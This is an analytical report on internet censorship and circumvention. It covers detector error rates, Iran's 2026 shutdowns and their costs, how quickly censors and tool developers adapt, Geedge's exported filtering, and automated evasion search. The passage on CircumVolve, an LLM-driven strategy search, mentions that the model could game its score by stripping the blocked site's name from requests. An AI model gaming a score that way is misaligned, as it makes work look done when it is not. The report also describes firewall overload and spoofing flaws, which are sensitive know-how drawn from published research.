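| False positive rate | Ordinary connections flagged, per million | Flags that are right if 1 connection in 1,000 is a proxy's | Flags that are right if 1 in 10,000 is |
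|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 63% | 15% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 89% | 46% |

The middle row matches what the nested-handshake detector achieved against Shadowsocks. Whether most of its flags are correct depends on how popular proxies are in the country. A censor who drives most users away from proxies will therefore find the remaining proxy traffic harder to block without wrongly blocking other traffic.

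Whether 8% is too low depends on how the censor's gain from stopping one proxy connection, B, compares with its loss from one wrongful block, C. Blocking everything the first detector flags is worthwhile if 850 × B is more than 9,990 × C, so B must be more than about twelve times C. With the 0.01% detector, B need only be more than about an eighth of C. Cutting off the whole country is the extreme case, equivalent to using a detector that flags every connection. With the same traffic, it is worthwhile only if B is more than 999 times C.

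These values change with events. kaiyanfan, in *GFW Technical Review 14*, a blog series on the Great Firewall, guesses that a false positive rate of even 0.1% would cause major disruption across China. But the firewall becomes noticeably more aggressive during the national legislature's yearly meeting, and circumvention tools that normally work may suddenly fail. The censor may be using the same detector and changing only the threshold for blocking.

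Developers can look for disguises for which a censor's obvious blocking rule would also block innocent traffic. QUICstep, which uses the newer web protocol QUIC, sends a connection's opening handshake through an encrypted tunnel and everything after it by the ordinary route. A censor could try to block every QUIC connection whose handshake it hadn't seen. But in a day of traffic from a university campus, 29% of 3.8 million QUIC connections had no visible handshake, often for innocent reasons such as a phone moving from one network to another, according to Circumvention Corpus, a collection of research summaries.

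### A relay that behaves like a client

A recent proxy detector shows how a low error rate can mislead. *Server, Client, or Relay?* (Almutairi, Harfoush and Viniotis, 2026) starts from the observation that most servers wait for connections, while a proxy both receives connections from its users and opens new ones to the sites they want. If a proxy does both from the same IP address, a censor might notice, however well the proxy disguises its traffic.

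They tested the idea on 17 terabytes of traffic that a Japanese research network recorded in one day in April 2025. The test flagged any foreign server that first received a connection from Japan and later opened one to a web server in Japan. It flagged 96 of 414 known relays, or 23%. It also flagged 214 servers in the ordinary group, but an outside database listed 35 of those as relays or VPNs. That left 179 of 97,651 ordinary servers wrongly flagged, or 0.18%.

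Although the false positive rate is under 0.2%, only 96 of the 275 flags were correct, or 35%. Relays were fairly common in this sample, at about one server in 237. If only one server in 1,000 were a relay, the share of correct flags would fall to 11%. The paper's overall accuracy of 99.5% is even less informative, because a detector that never flagged anything would have classified about 99.6% of the servers correctly.

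The researchers had planned two further stages that their data didn't allow. One would examine only addresses at companies that rent out servers, and the other would check whether a suspect was visiting news and social media sites or just fetching software updates. Both would probably reduce the errors. The low detection rate may be harder to improve. People use proxies mainly to reach foreign sites, and a connection from a foreign proxy to a foreign site may never cross the censor's network. A proxy could also receive connections at one address and make its own from another.

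### Waiting for more evidence

A censor usually wants to block a server, so it can judge a busy one by many connections together instead of judging each separately. Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, measured how much this helps. They recorded two weeks of traffic on a university's Wi-Fi network, about 54 million connections to some 600,000 destinations, and added connections from their own Tor users.

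One test used a detector for obfs4 rebuilt from earlier research. When half the connections were obfs4, 97% of the detector's flags were correct, but only 3% were correct when one connection in 1,000 was obfs4. The detector wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary connections overall, but 13% of those on rarely used ports. A censor who looked only at the average could break specialised systems that matter a great deal to some people.

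Adjusting the detector by hand to fit obfs4 made it far more precise, but it then missed more than half of the obfs4 connections, and a small change to the protocol defeated it completely. A neural network that saw only the sizes and directions of packets caught practically all the obfs4 connections. But when one in 1,000 connections used obfs4, only 26% of the network's flags were correct, which is still too few for a cautious censor.

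The researchers then counted, for each server, how many connections the neural network had examined and how many it had flagged. They classified a server as a proxy if the flagged share was above the midpoint between the network's detection rate and its false positive rate. To keep the chance of a mistake below α, the censor waits until it has seen this many connections:

n ≥ ln(4 ÷ α²) ÷ (t − f)²

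For a one-in-a-million chance of error, the neural network needed 32 connections. The formula gives similarly low numbers for much worse detectors. The one that caught 85% of proxy connections and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would need 42, even though only 8% of its flags were right.

In the experiment, judging servers by a single connection produced more than 1,000 false positives. After 20 connections there was about one, and after at most 38 there were none, and the method still found all 15 of the researchers' bridges. Storing the counts takes only 14 bits per server and port. Running the neural network on every connection is more demanding, but Wails and colleagues estimated that about 50 graphics processors, costing at most $250,000, could handle the traffic on a major internet link.

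So rarity protects a proxy from being blocked on its first connection, but not for long if many people use it. Even a private proxy may not be safe, since some tools open hundreds of connections in one browsing session. Fares and colleagues simulated a "profiling" censor based on this reasoning, and Snowflake's short-lived proxies are the best available defense against it.

But the formula assumes that the detector's errors are independent, and they often won't be. If a company's server runs an unusual program whose traffic resembles a proxy's, the detector may flag it every time, and waiting for more connections will only make the censor more confident in the mistake. This rarely happened on the one campus studied, but a country has a much greater variety of software. The study also tested only 15 bridges, all with fixed addresses. And wrongly blocking a server does more harm than wrongly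 blocking a connection, because it cuts off everyone who uses that server.

### Iran's shutdowns

A government can also decide to accept the damage. Iran has done so repeatedly, and it can act quickly because nearly all its international traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes the earlier cases.

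| Start | Length | What Iran cut | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Nearly all outside access | Some domestic access |
| September 2022 | About 100 hours, over two weeks of nights | Mobile networks | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | About 90% of international traffic | Selected domestic services |
| 8 January 2026 | 10 to 20 days, depending on the count | Almost everything, including domestic networks | Very little |
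| 28 February 2026 | 88 days | About 99% of outside access | Most domestic services |

The authorities tried to save money with the 2022 curfews. Cutting off phones at night made protests harder to organise but kept most businesses online. In January 2026, during another wave of protests, they took no such precautions. International traffic began to collapse at 16:30 UTC on January 8 and had nearly stopped a little over two hours later. Even landlines and officials' privileged SIM cards were affected at first.

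An allowlist followed at the end of January. According to Aceto and colleagues, approved services included Google search, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT, GitHub and PlayStation. WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown, was completely blocked. Traffic was about a quarter of its earlier level. At the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, businesspeople could apply for wider access if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed IP address and signed a pledge not to misuse it.

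On February 28, after American and Israeli air strikes began, Iran's government cut the country off from the internet again. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that connectivity first dropped sharply at about 10:30 a.m. and fell to nearly zero at about 3:30 p.m. By April 5, it was the longest nationwide shutdown on record in any country, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Iran's internet blackout longest nationwide shutdown on record* (2026).

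*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured the shutdown from outside the country. Before January, a regular scan of the internet could find about 935,000 Iranian machines. By late March it found 10,000 or 11,000, about 1%. Iran's networks kept announcing that they could receive traffic, but the state company's gateway discarded what arrived. In the 2019 shutdown, Iran had withdrawn many of those announcements, which made that shutdown much easier to detect.

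### What still got through

Circumvention tools worked fairly well during Iran's June 2025 shutdown, which blocked only some protocols. Psiphon kept 1.5 million simultaneous users, about a third of its normal number in Iran, according to research summarised by Lantern. But in the first days of the shutdown that began on January 8, 2026, most tools were useless. Disguising traffic as another kind only helps if the censor lets that kind across the border, and for a time it let almost nothing through.

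The 2026 blackout from February to May was nearly as complete. Cloudflare (2026) recorded traffic at well under 1% of earlier levels, and much of what remained came from people with permission to connect. Traffic began to rise on May 18, eight days before the official restoration. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) attributed the increase mainly to approved users, but also to new circumvention services and techniques. Some addresses that appeared to have stayed online had never been behind the gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that part of the address space registered as Iranian, including that of the large hosting company ArvanCloud, was reachable through foreign networks.

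Satellite links avoid the gateway because a terminal sends its traffic to a satellite, which can pass it to a ground station in another country. Aceto and colleagues' study of January covers Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and tools that pass data directly between users' devices. To stop satellite access, a state has to jam the radio signal or find the terminals. But a terminal costs far more than a free app and is harder to hide, so satellite links are more useful for getting news out of a country than for giving millions of people their usual internet access.

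Garfinkel and Dafoe's saturation condition is met when a defender who invests enough can cover every point. Iran came very close to meeting it for the cables, and the great majority of the population had no working route for almost three months. This also counts against claim 1, that the side needing only one success has the advantage. A few people with satellite terminals or approved SIM cards did succeed, but that did little for the other 90 million.

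Iran's case is weaker evidence for claim 2, that growth on both sides eventually favours the defender. Iran closed the gaps by no longer trying to tell proxies from other traffic, not by getting better at finding proxies. It had that option long before anyone built a neural network to detect obfs4. The state suffered mainly through lost business and public anger, so counting only its spending on filtering equipment would greatly understate the burden of defense.

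### The price of a shutdown

Published estimates of the economic cost are less independent than they look. In late January 2026 Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the damage from internet disruption at 5,000 billion tomans a day, including side effects. ASL19 (2026), which works on internet freedom in Iran, converts this to about $38 million. Iran Daily's *Pezeshkian urged to restore stable Internet amid billion-dollar outages* gives a two-month total of 300,000 billion tomans, exactly sixty times the minister's figure. It converts this to $1.62 billion, or only $27 million a day, because it uses a much weaker exchange rate for the toman. ThePrint's *Iran’s 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) gives a total of over $2.6 billion by day 70, or about $37 million a day.

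IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* reports a higher estimate from Afshin Kolahi, an official of the Iran Chamber of Commerce. He put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and the total, with indirect losses, at up to $80 million. Over 88 days, $38 million a day comes to about $3.3 billion and $80 million a day to about $7 billion. The daily losses are between 40 and 90 cents per person.

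Neither daily figure is likely to hold for a whole shutdown. The minister was speaking just after a shutdown that had also disrupted domestic services, so the estimate may be too high for a shutdown that mostly spared them. But both figures may be too low for a long shutdown, because a firm that can survive ten days without customers may not survive ninety. Kolahi said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin.

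These costs didn't prevent the shutdown or end it quickly, and the officials who could order a shutdown didn't necessarily have to answer for them. A ceasefire took effect on April 8, but access began to return only on May 26, after a new government committee voted 9 to 2 to restore it. In a national survey that a presidential deputy published the next day, only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the existing restrictions, and 47.5% reported harm to business or lost income. Four opponents of the committee had meanwhile persuaded a court to suspend its decisions, but the restoration went ahead.

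Internet access also returned only in part. Filterwatch reports that traffic had reached about 60% of its early January level by May 28, with artificial delays and severe limits on UDP. A limit on all UDP traffic also stops a tool like QUICstep, no matter how many innocent connections resemble the tool's own. In early June, ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found that the VPNs many Iranians had relied on were no longer effective or affordable.

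### Making isolation cheaper

The National Information Network, Iran's domestic internet, is one reason the second shutdown of 2026 could last so much longer than the first. In the first, in January, the authorities disrupted the domestic network along with everything else. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), a report by IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, calls this a rushed, "blunt force" reaction. In the second, after February 28, people could still use domestic websites, and the government later added a version of Google search. The war probably also made officials more willing to accept the harm a shutdown causes.

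Domestic services only partly replace foreign ones. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* cites an estimate that 83% of Iran's online businesses sold through platforms such as Instagram, WhatsApp and Telegram. A shop can move to a domestic app, but it loses its Instagram followers and any customers abroad.

The government can further lower C, the average cost of a wrongful block, without improving detection, by exempting the people who would be most costly to disconnect. Officials and other favoured users have "white" SIM cards that bypass the filters. On April 14, 2026 the government formally introduced Internet Pro, which sells wider access to approved businesses and professionals. This also gives some of the most influential firms less reason to complain. The service outlasted the shutdown. Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی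 برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) reports that during new disruptions in August, one user told a broadcaster that only Internet Pro customers could connect, at ten times the usual price.

Russia has combined shutdowns and exemptions mainly on mobile networks. During 2025, officials cut mobile data in many regions for hours or days at a time, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones. That September, the digital development ministry published a first list of services to keep available during the shutdowns, including the state services portal, domestic social networks and large online shops. Like Iran's curfews in 2022, this approach left most fixed connections working. It was also more selective than the 2018 campaign against Telegram, when Russia blocked millions of cloud addresses and disrupted Russian companies.

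Russia has since found a way to avoid much of the detection problem. Under ministry guidelines that took effect on April 15, 2026, popular apps are supposed to detect VPNs and restrict access for people who use them. The research group RKS Global examined 30 popular Android apps and found that 22 could detect a VPN and 19 of those reported it to their servers, according to Circumvention Corpus. An app can usually check through the phone's operating system whether a VPN is running, so it doesn't have to infer this from patterns in encrypted traffic. The app still can't easily distinguish a company's VPN from one that someone uses to read banned news. But the user can restore access by switching the VPN off, so a wrongful restriction does the state much less harm than wrongly blocking a server.

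## Which side adapts faster, and does the richer side win?

When circumventors open a new route, the censor has to notice it, work out how to recognise it and change its equipment. When the censor closes a route, developers have to find out what changed, write a fix and get it to users. Researchers have timed several of these steps.

### Blocking addresses that anyone can read

Tor Browser's default bridges are the easiest case for a censor. The browser includes their addresses for people who don't want to request a private bridge, so anyone can read them. In *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, Fifield and Tsai (2016) tried to connect to new default bridges from China, Iran and the United States every 20 minutes for about five months. The bridges used obfs4, which resists active probing, so a censor would have had to learn of them from Tor's own publications.

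China blocked the five batches of new Tor bridges 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after their release, while Iran blocked none of them. China could have acted sooner, because the addresses appeared in Tor's public bug tracker and source code before each release. In one case, the block came 57 days after the first public mention.

All the bridges in a batch stopped working within the same 20 minutes, during Chinese working hours on a weekday. Fifield and Tsai inferred that people found the addresses by hand and an automatic process then blocked them. The firewall blocked only the port that a bridge used, so the same machine could return on another port. They pointed out that developers could exploit this by changing ports slightly faster than the censor responded, but left open how long the censor would take to notice.

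Fifield, Tsai and Zhong (2017) found in *Detecting Censor Detection* that China took about five weeks to respond when Tor changed its bridges' ports. Tor released a browser with the new ports on September 16, 2016, and on October 19 China began blocking the bridges' whole addresses, including ports that Tor was holding in reserve. China also began blocking new bridges soon after they entered Tor's source code, in one case nearly four weeks before the release. To find out whether a person was reading the code, the researchers added one bridge normally and put another on a line marked for computers to ignore. The firewall at first blocked only the normal bridge. It blocked the other after a later version removed the mark, which suggests that a program was reading the file.

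The 2016 paper had described both weaknesses that China fixed that October. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is uncomfortable for researchers who publish such findings, because the paper may have helped the censors.

China had moved even faster in 2014 against VPN Gate, a circumvention system with a central directory of servers. Fifield and colleagues summarise its operators' account. The firewall blocked the directory three days after launch, and a day later it was automatically collecting and blocking server addresses. The operators identified and blocked the machine that collected the addresses, so the censor switched to several machines. The operators then mixed unrelated addresses into the server list, which would have made the censor block innocent servers. Six days later, the firewall began checking that each server belonged to VPN Gate.

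### Three years to filter QUIC

Censors take longer to adapt to a new protocol than to a new address. QUIC, which the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised in 2021, carried over 30% of web requests in 2024 by Cloudflare's estimate. It encrypts even its first packet, which contains the site's name. But the key depends only on information that anyone watching the connection can read, so a censor can decrypt that packet if it is willing to do so for every new connection.

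China began doing this on April 7, 2024. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues (2025) worked out how the blocking works in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*. When the firewall finds a forbidden name, it discards everything the user sends to that port on the server for three minutes. To reduce its workload, it examines only the first packet of an exchange, and only if the sender's port number is higher than the receiver's, as it usually is when a user contacts a website. In an hour of traffic at an American university, this port rule would have covered 92% of QUIC opening packets while letting the firewall skip about 70% of all packets sent over UDP, the protocol QUIC runs on.

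These shortcuts left gaps. A user could get through by sending one packet of random data first, which a real server ignores, or by splitting the site's name across packets. From September 2024, changes to Google's Chrome browser, including larger encryption keys, accidentally opened a similar gap by making its opening message too big for one packet. The firewall didn't put the pieces back together.

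Circumvention tools followed later. The software library quic-go, on which several tools depend, began splitting the name in a version released on May 23, 2025. Four popular tools had the change by June 7, fourteen months after the filter began but only about two weeks after the library's release. *QUICstep* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a countermeasure a year before the filter existed, so a lack of ideas doesn't explain the wait. Countering the filter was also less urgent for ordinary browsing than for proxies that run over QUIC, because browsers usually contact a site by an older protocol first, where the firewall's other filters apply.

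### An upgrade that could be overloaded

Decrypting so many packets created a bottleneck. The QUIC filter caught only a small fraction of forbidden connections during the busy daytime and more in the early morning, which led Zohaib and colleagues to suspect a shortage of computing power. They sent up to 1.5 million QUIC opening packets a second from the United States towards a large block of Chinese addresses. They limited how far each packet could travel, so that it passed the firewall but expired before reaching anyone's computer. Meanwhile, a machine in Beijing tried to open forbidden connections.

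At 1.2 million packets a second, more than 60% of the forbidden connections got through. Random packets of the same length had no such effect, and the network itself didn't slow down, so the cause was almost certainly the decryption. As a rough model, suppose the equipment can decrypt c packets a second, ordinary users send q and an attacker adds a. Once q + a exceeds c,

share of packets inspected ≈ c ÷ (q + a)

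Increasing the firewall's load takes few resources. Even packets that failed to decrypt used up the firewall's time, so the sender could repeat one prepared packet without doing any encryption. The full test used less than 4 gigabits a second, under a tenth of the capacity of the researchers' connection.

The filter also allowed outsiders to cut off innocent people. A single forbidden packet triggers the three-minute block, and UDP doesn't verify who sent it. An attacker could forge packets in someone else's name and make the firewall block that person's connection to a server across the border. Zohaib and colleagues tried this on their own machines in 32 cloud regions and severely disrupted 17 of them. The same method could cut China off from foreign DNS servers.

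### A leak in the firewall's memory

The censor also has to repair equipment it already has. *Wallbleed* (Fan, Sippe and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in one kind of device that forges DNS answers in China. A DNS query gives the length of each part of a site's name before the part itself, so "rsf.org" becomes 3, "rsf", 3, "org". When the researchers changed the second 3 to 32, the device didn't check whether the query was that long. It read past the end of the query into its own memory and copied what it found there into the forged answer. One query could reveal up to 125 bytes of memory.

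Some of those bytes were other people's internet traffic. The researchers confirmed this by sending marked packets past the firewall and recovering the marks in later answers. Five billion answers contained over 2 million cookies, the small files that can keep people logged in to websites, and nearly 27,000 web address parameters with passwords, according to *A Tale of Two Leaks*, a Chaos Computer Club talk on the research.

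China's engineers finished a first repair on November 1, 2023, but a slightly different query still worked. They took almost five more months to fix that.

The QUIC filter and Wallbleed show that a defender's investment can add gaps as well as remove them, because each inspection device is a complicated program that has to process whatever strangers send it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, investment only removes gaps.

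### From a working fix to a user's phone

Developers can have a fix long before most users do. In May 2022 Russia blocked Snowflake by recognising the opening message of DTLS, a version of TLS for UDP, and Tor's developers changed the message in response. Lantern reports in *WebRTC-based pluggable transport* that Russia began a new round of DTLS filtering against Snowflake on March 30, 2026, again targeting the opening message, and that an experimental option that disguised this message got past the filter. Work on that disguise had begun by 2024, when a volunteer said in *Status of snowflake covert-dtls-test?*, a discussion on a Tor mailing list, that the existing patch was outdated and the new one had unresolved problems.

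A new default bridge usually appears in a Tor Browser release a few weeks after a developer proposes it, and installed browsers then update themselves. But iPhone users in China may never get a fix. Apple's Chinese store doesn't offer VPN apps and iPhones don't accept other stores, as Batke and Edelson note in *The Future of the Locknet*, a study of China's internet controls.

| Change | Who responded | Time taken | Source |
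|---|---|---|---|
| VPN Gate launches, 2014 | China | 3 days to block the directory | Fifield and colleagues |
| Tor releases new default bridges, 2015–16 | China | 2 to 36 days | Fifield and Tsai |
| Tor rotates bridge ports, September 2016 | China | About 5 weeks | Fifield and colleagues |
| QUIC becomes a standard, 2021 | China | About 3 years | Zohaib and colleagues |
| China blocks random-looking traffic, November 2021 | Shadowsocks developers | 68 days until they heard of a fix, then 1 day | Wu and colleagues |
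| First Wallbleed repair proves incomplete, November 2023 | China | Almost 5 months | Fan and colleagues |
| China filters QUIC by site name, April 2024 | Tool developers | About 14 months | Zohaib and colleagues |

Neither side is faster at everything. China can add an address to a list within days, but took years to build a filter for a new protocol. Small projects can release a known fix within days or weeks, but finding one for Shadowsocks took over two months. These are the cases that researchers happened to measure, and a censor's quiet or unsuccessful responses are easy to miss.

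### Working in public against a secret opponent

Diagnosis is slow partly because Tor's developers know less about the censor than the censor knows about Tor. *Towards a Censorship Analyser for Tor*, a 2013 paper that Lantern summarises, calls the contest highly asymmetric because Tor publishes its code, designs and data while the Great Firewall is a black box. Chinese officials could read new bridge addresses in Tor's code. Outside researchers have to rent servers in China and infer the firewall's rules from which packets arrive.

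Researchers don't have a full list of what censors block. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leaked files of Geedge Networks, the Chinese filtering contractor, and tested them from five locations. Of the names they found censored, 93.7% were missing from both of the lists researchers use most. Many of the missing names may belong to obscure sites, so the lists may omit a smaller share of the censorship that matters to users.

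Openness makes it hard to decide whether to publish a new technique. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the effect of publication depends on whether an adequate defense is possible and whether others would discover the knowledge anyway. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research. In censorship, the censor is the defender, so circumvention researchers usually want to avoid disclosures that help the defender.

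The case for publishing is strongest when many tools need the technique and the censor can't easily counter it. For example, a firewall short of computing power needs more hardware or a different design. Zohaib and colleagues add that simple tricks have worked for years because the censor has limited resources and other priorities, while small projects don't face the same bureaucracy. Publication also reaches the engineers who design future protocols, who can learn that requiring even slightly more computation to read each packet may strain a national filter.

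The case against publishing a censor's weakness is strongest when the censor can fix it easily. China, for example, could defeat port rotation by blocking whole IP addresses. Research on detecting circumvention tools carries a further risk because it gives the censor a method. Withholding code seems to slow a censor down, judging by the MESA Lab's notes on nested handshakes, but it also makes the results harder for other researchers to check.

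Researchers have treated flaws in the firewall differently depending on who could be harmed. In January 2025, Zohaib and colleagues told China's computer emergency team and Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, about the flaw that let outsiders cut people off. They recommended removing the filter. Nobody replied, but 50 days later the firewall stopped reacting to QUIC connections from outside China, which partly solved the problem. The overload flaw harmed no users, so the team told only anti-censorship developers about it before publishing.

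Fan and colleagues planned to report Wallbleed eventually, because it endangered users and fixing it wouldn't improve the blocking. They first studied it for more than two years, and the censor fixed it before they had reported it. Their research taught outsiders a great deal about the firewall, but users' data remained exposed in the meantime.

### What Geedge sells

The censor's secrecy failed on a larger scale on September 11, 2025, when about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and the MESA Lab appeared online. GFW Report traces the lab to a team of seven people at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in January 2012. By 2016 the lab had contracts worth more than 35 million a year (presumably yuan, or about $5 million). Geedge was founded in 2018, with Fang as chief scientist and one of the original seven as chief technology officer. Much of the company's technical staff came from the lab.

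Geedge's main product is the Tiangou Secure Gateway, which telecom operators install to inspect and filter traffic. Related software lets officials search for VPN users and issue new blocking rules. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) reports that foreign clients choose which VPNs to block or allow, while Geedge updates the underlying system remotely. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that Geedge employees in China also manage clients' systems, and that students at the MESA Lab get data about internet users in the clients' countries.

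Lantern reports that Kazakhstan became the company's first foreign client in 2018, and that the company later supplied Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan. Filtering continued in Pakistan after the foreign supplier Sandvine left in 2023, because the company took over and apparently reused some of Sandvine's hardware. In Myanmar, Lantern cites measurements by the monitoring project OONI showing that access to Psiphon was "highly limited" from June 2024 to March 2025.

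These sales let smaller censors adapt faster. According to Lantern's summary, InterSecLab, a research group that spent nine months on the files, concluded that a government can now buy filtering comparable to China's without a long engineering programme of its own. Geedge keeps a shared database of VPN, proxy and bridge addresses from all its installations, so once one customer exposes a server, the others can block it almost immediately. Tool developers can no longer assume that a server China has found will keep working in Ethiopia.

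Like its opponents, Geedge saves money by using other people's free software. Tong and Cai list widely used open-source databases and data-processing tools among the components it uses.

### Money and control of the cables

Nobody has a reliable total for what either side spends. Russia's record budget of 60 billion rubles over three years is one of the few published figures for a censor, and it covers only traffic filtering. Tong and Cai found little about prices or contract terms in the Geedge files. Censorship spending is also hard to isolate, because censors use the same equipment for surveillance and the law requires telecom operators and online platforms to do much of the work. The economic damage from wrongful blocks can far exceed the equipment budget, as Iran's shutdowns showed.

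Spending on circumvention is just as hard to add up. Meek's operators had to pay cloud companies, but volunteers supply Snowflake's proxies for free. China also has a commercial market in circumvention services known as "airports", whose revenue nobody publishes. It isn't clear whether Google's work on Chrome should count, since it helped users past the QUIC filter by accident.

Projects that give their tools away are short of money. One provider, quoted by Batke and Edelson, said that "this operation doesn't pay one cent". Charging users would be risky, because payments can identify them. Research has lost money too. During the American funding cuts of 2025, the National Science Foundation ended one of the grants behind the QUIC study early, which Zohaib and colleagues say significantly affected their work. Such cuts could also hurt tool developers, who often depend on academic researchers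 to find out how a new block works.

Money can't buy circumventors control of the network. Batke and Edelson attribute much of China's success to its direct or indirect control of the equipment that carries traffic, and to its few connections with the outside world. *Censorship Resistance as a Side-Effect*, a 2014 paper that Lantern summarises, argues that the censor has a lasting advantage because dissidents depend on infrastructure the state controls. Iran's 88-day shutdown supports that argument in the case of a state willing to cut off nearly everyone.

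A censor that controls the cables still has to work out which packets to discard. China controlled its international connections throughout the three years before it began filtering QUIC by site name. Russia's traffic was spread over hundreds of networks, so it had to install filtering boxes throughout the country to get similar control. Money can therefore make up for a less centralised network, but it doesn't guarantee success. Russia failed to block Telegram in 2018 despite having far more resources than the company.

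### What the delays imply for claims 2 and 3

Claim 2 is that equal growth helps the attacker first and the defender later. China's response to default bridges looks like the later phase, since it went from blocking them weeks after release to blocking them beforehand. But default bridges are a short, public list, so blocking them is weak evidence about private proxies. The firewall caught a smaller share of forbidden QUIC connections as traffic grew, which is closer to Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of missiles and interceptors. A proper test would require the share of all new routes that China closed each year and both sides' investment. Those figures don't exist, so the claim remains unproven.

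Claim 3, that advantages are short-lived, is right about particular addresses and many loopholes. Tor's port rotation worked for about five weeks. Tor started distributing WebTunnel bridges in December 2024, and they worked well for months before censors began rapidly blocking the ones it gave out, as the Tor Project's *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* describes.

The claim is wrong about some methods of blocking. Two studies had documented China's forged DNS answers by 2002, and the firewall was still sending them in 2024. Users can get past the forged answers, but they then meet filters that check addresses and site names. Batke and Edelson observe that the system has mostly kept the same core technologies for over twenty years and added new equipment as needed. An old method can therefore remain useful to a censor as one layer among several, long after users have learned to get past it.

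## What have automation and machine learning done for each side so far?

Circumventors spend much of their time working out what a censor has changed. Researchers traditionally collect reports of a block, guess what triggers it, write a countermeasure and test it from inside the country. Levin (2020), in *Combatting nation-state censorship*, said this takes much longer than censors need to update their systems. China's three-year wait before filtering QUIC by site name is an exception, but Shadowsocks developers waited more than two months for a fix after the November 2021 blocking. By then, Levin's group had automated part of the work.

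### Breeding ways past a filter

The group's program, Geneva (2019), is a genetic algorithm, which searches by trial, selection and random variation. It looks for differences in how a filter and a web server interpret the same packets, without any theory of where those differences are. The filter follows a huge number of connections at once and takes shortcuts. If it interprets an unusual packet differently from the server, it may lose track of a connection that the server still follows correctly.

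Each Geneva strategy is a short set of instructions for handling certain packets, built from four operations: drop the packet, duplicate it, split it, or alter its fields. According to *Paper summary*, a forum post about the research, Geneva starts with random or known strategies and tries each against the censor. It scores a strategy mainly on whether it evades the censor, with deductions for long instructions and extra traffic. It then makes random changes to strategies and swaps parts between them, favouring those with high scores.

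In the laboratory, Geneva rediscovered 30 of 36 already published evasion strategies, according to Lantern. Against the real Great Firewall it succeeded in 23 of 27 sessions, each lasting four to eight hours. The live result matters more, because the program started with no information about the firewall's weaknesses. But the successful strategies had a lot in common, and Geneva's researchers sorted them into four "species", eight subspecies (five of them new) and 21 variants. If the strategies in a species exploit the same weakness, the censor could disable many variants with one repair.

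By September 2020 Geneva had found dozens of new strategies in China, India, Iran and Kazakhstan. Some of them ran entirely on the server, so users didn't have to install or update anything, which is one of the slowest steps in responding to a block. Lantern reports that Psiphon has adopted server-side evasion in a component called packetman. Server-side evasion helps only if the operator of the foreign server cooperates, and researchers still needed to control a client in the censored network while searching for strategies.

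Geneva mostly altered the headers that guide packets across the network. *GET /out*, a 2022 follow-up, automated the search for changes to the messages themselves and found 77 strategies for HTTP and nine for DNS. A strategy's success could depend on the type and version of the destination server. These protocols normally carry readable text, so a program can change part of a message and leave the rest usable. The receiver rejects an encrypted message if part of it has been changed at random.

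### A language model that writes and tests programs

CircumVolve, which its developers presented at the ACM CCS security conference in November 2026, replaces Geneva's fixed operations with a large language model that writes code. The doctoral students Ali Zohaib and Jade Sheffey developed it under the supervision of Amir Houmansadr, according to UMass Amherst's *Researchers Use AI to Outsmart Nation-State Internet Censorship* (2026). Zohaib had helped expose China's QUIC filter, and Houmansadr had co-written *The Parrot is Dead*.

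Each strategy is an ordinary Python program, so it can decrypt a message, change it and encrypt it again. The anoni.net community's *CircumVolve, a study using large language models to search for censorship evasion* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method outside the research paper. The search works as follows.

1. Researchers describe a protocol and the way a censor blocks it, and write a test for judging strategies.
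2. The language model writes a program that changes how the connection's packets or messages look.
3. The system runs the program against a simulated censor, or from a rented server inside the censored country.
4. The model receives the score, the packets decoded into text, and any error messages.
5. The model uses that information to rewrite the program, and the system keeps the versions that score well for further rounds.

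The fourth step is an important difference from Geneva, whose genetic algorithm scores each strategy and then makes another random change. A language model can also use what happened to the packets to choose its next change. For example, if a server rejected a message because one length field was wrong, the model can correct that field and keep the rest.

A strategy scores highly only if it gets past the censor and receives a correct response from the destination server. Without the second condition, the model could score highly by deleting the blocked site's name from the request, which would get the request past the censor but wouldn't get the user the page.

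The simulated censor is OpenGFW, a free program that lets researchers trace why a strategy worked, whereas on a real network they can see only whether it worked. The live tests covered DNS, TCP/IP, HTTP, TLS and QUIC in China, Iran, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The researchers tested each protocol in two or three of these countries, depending on what each country blocks, and finished the tests in Iran before the shutdown of February 28, 2026.

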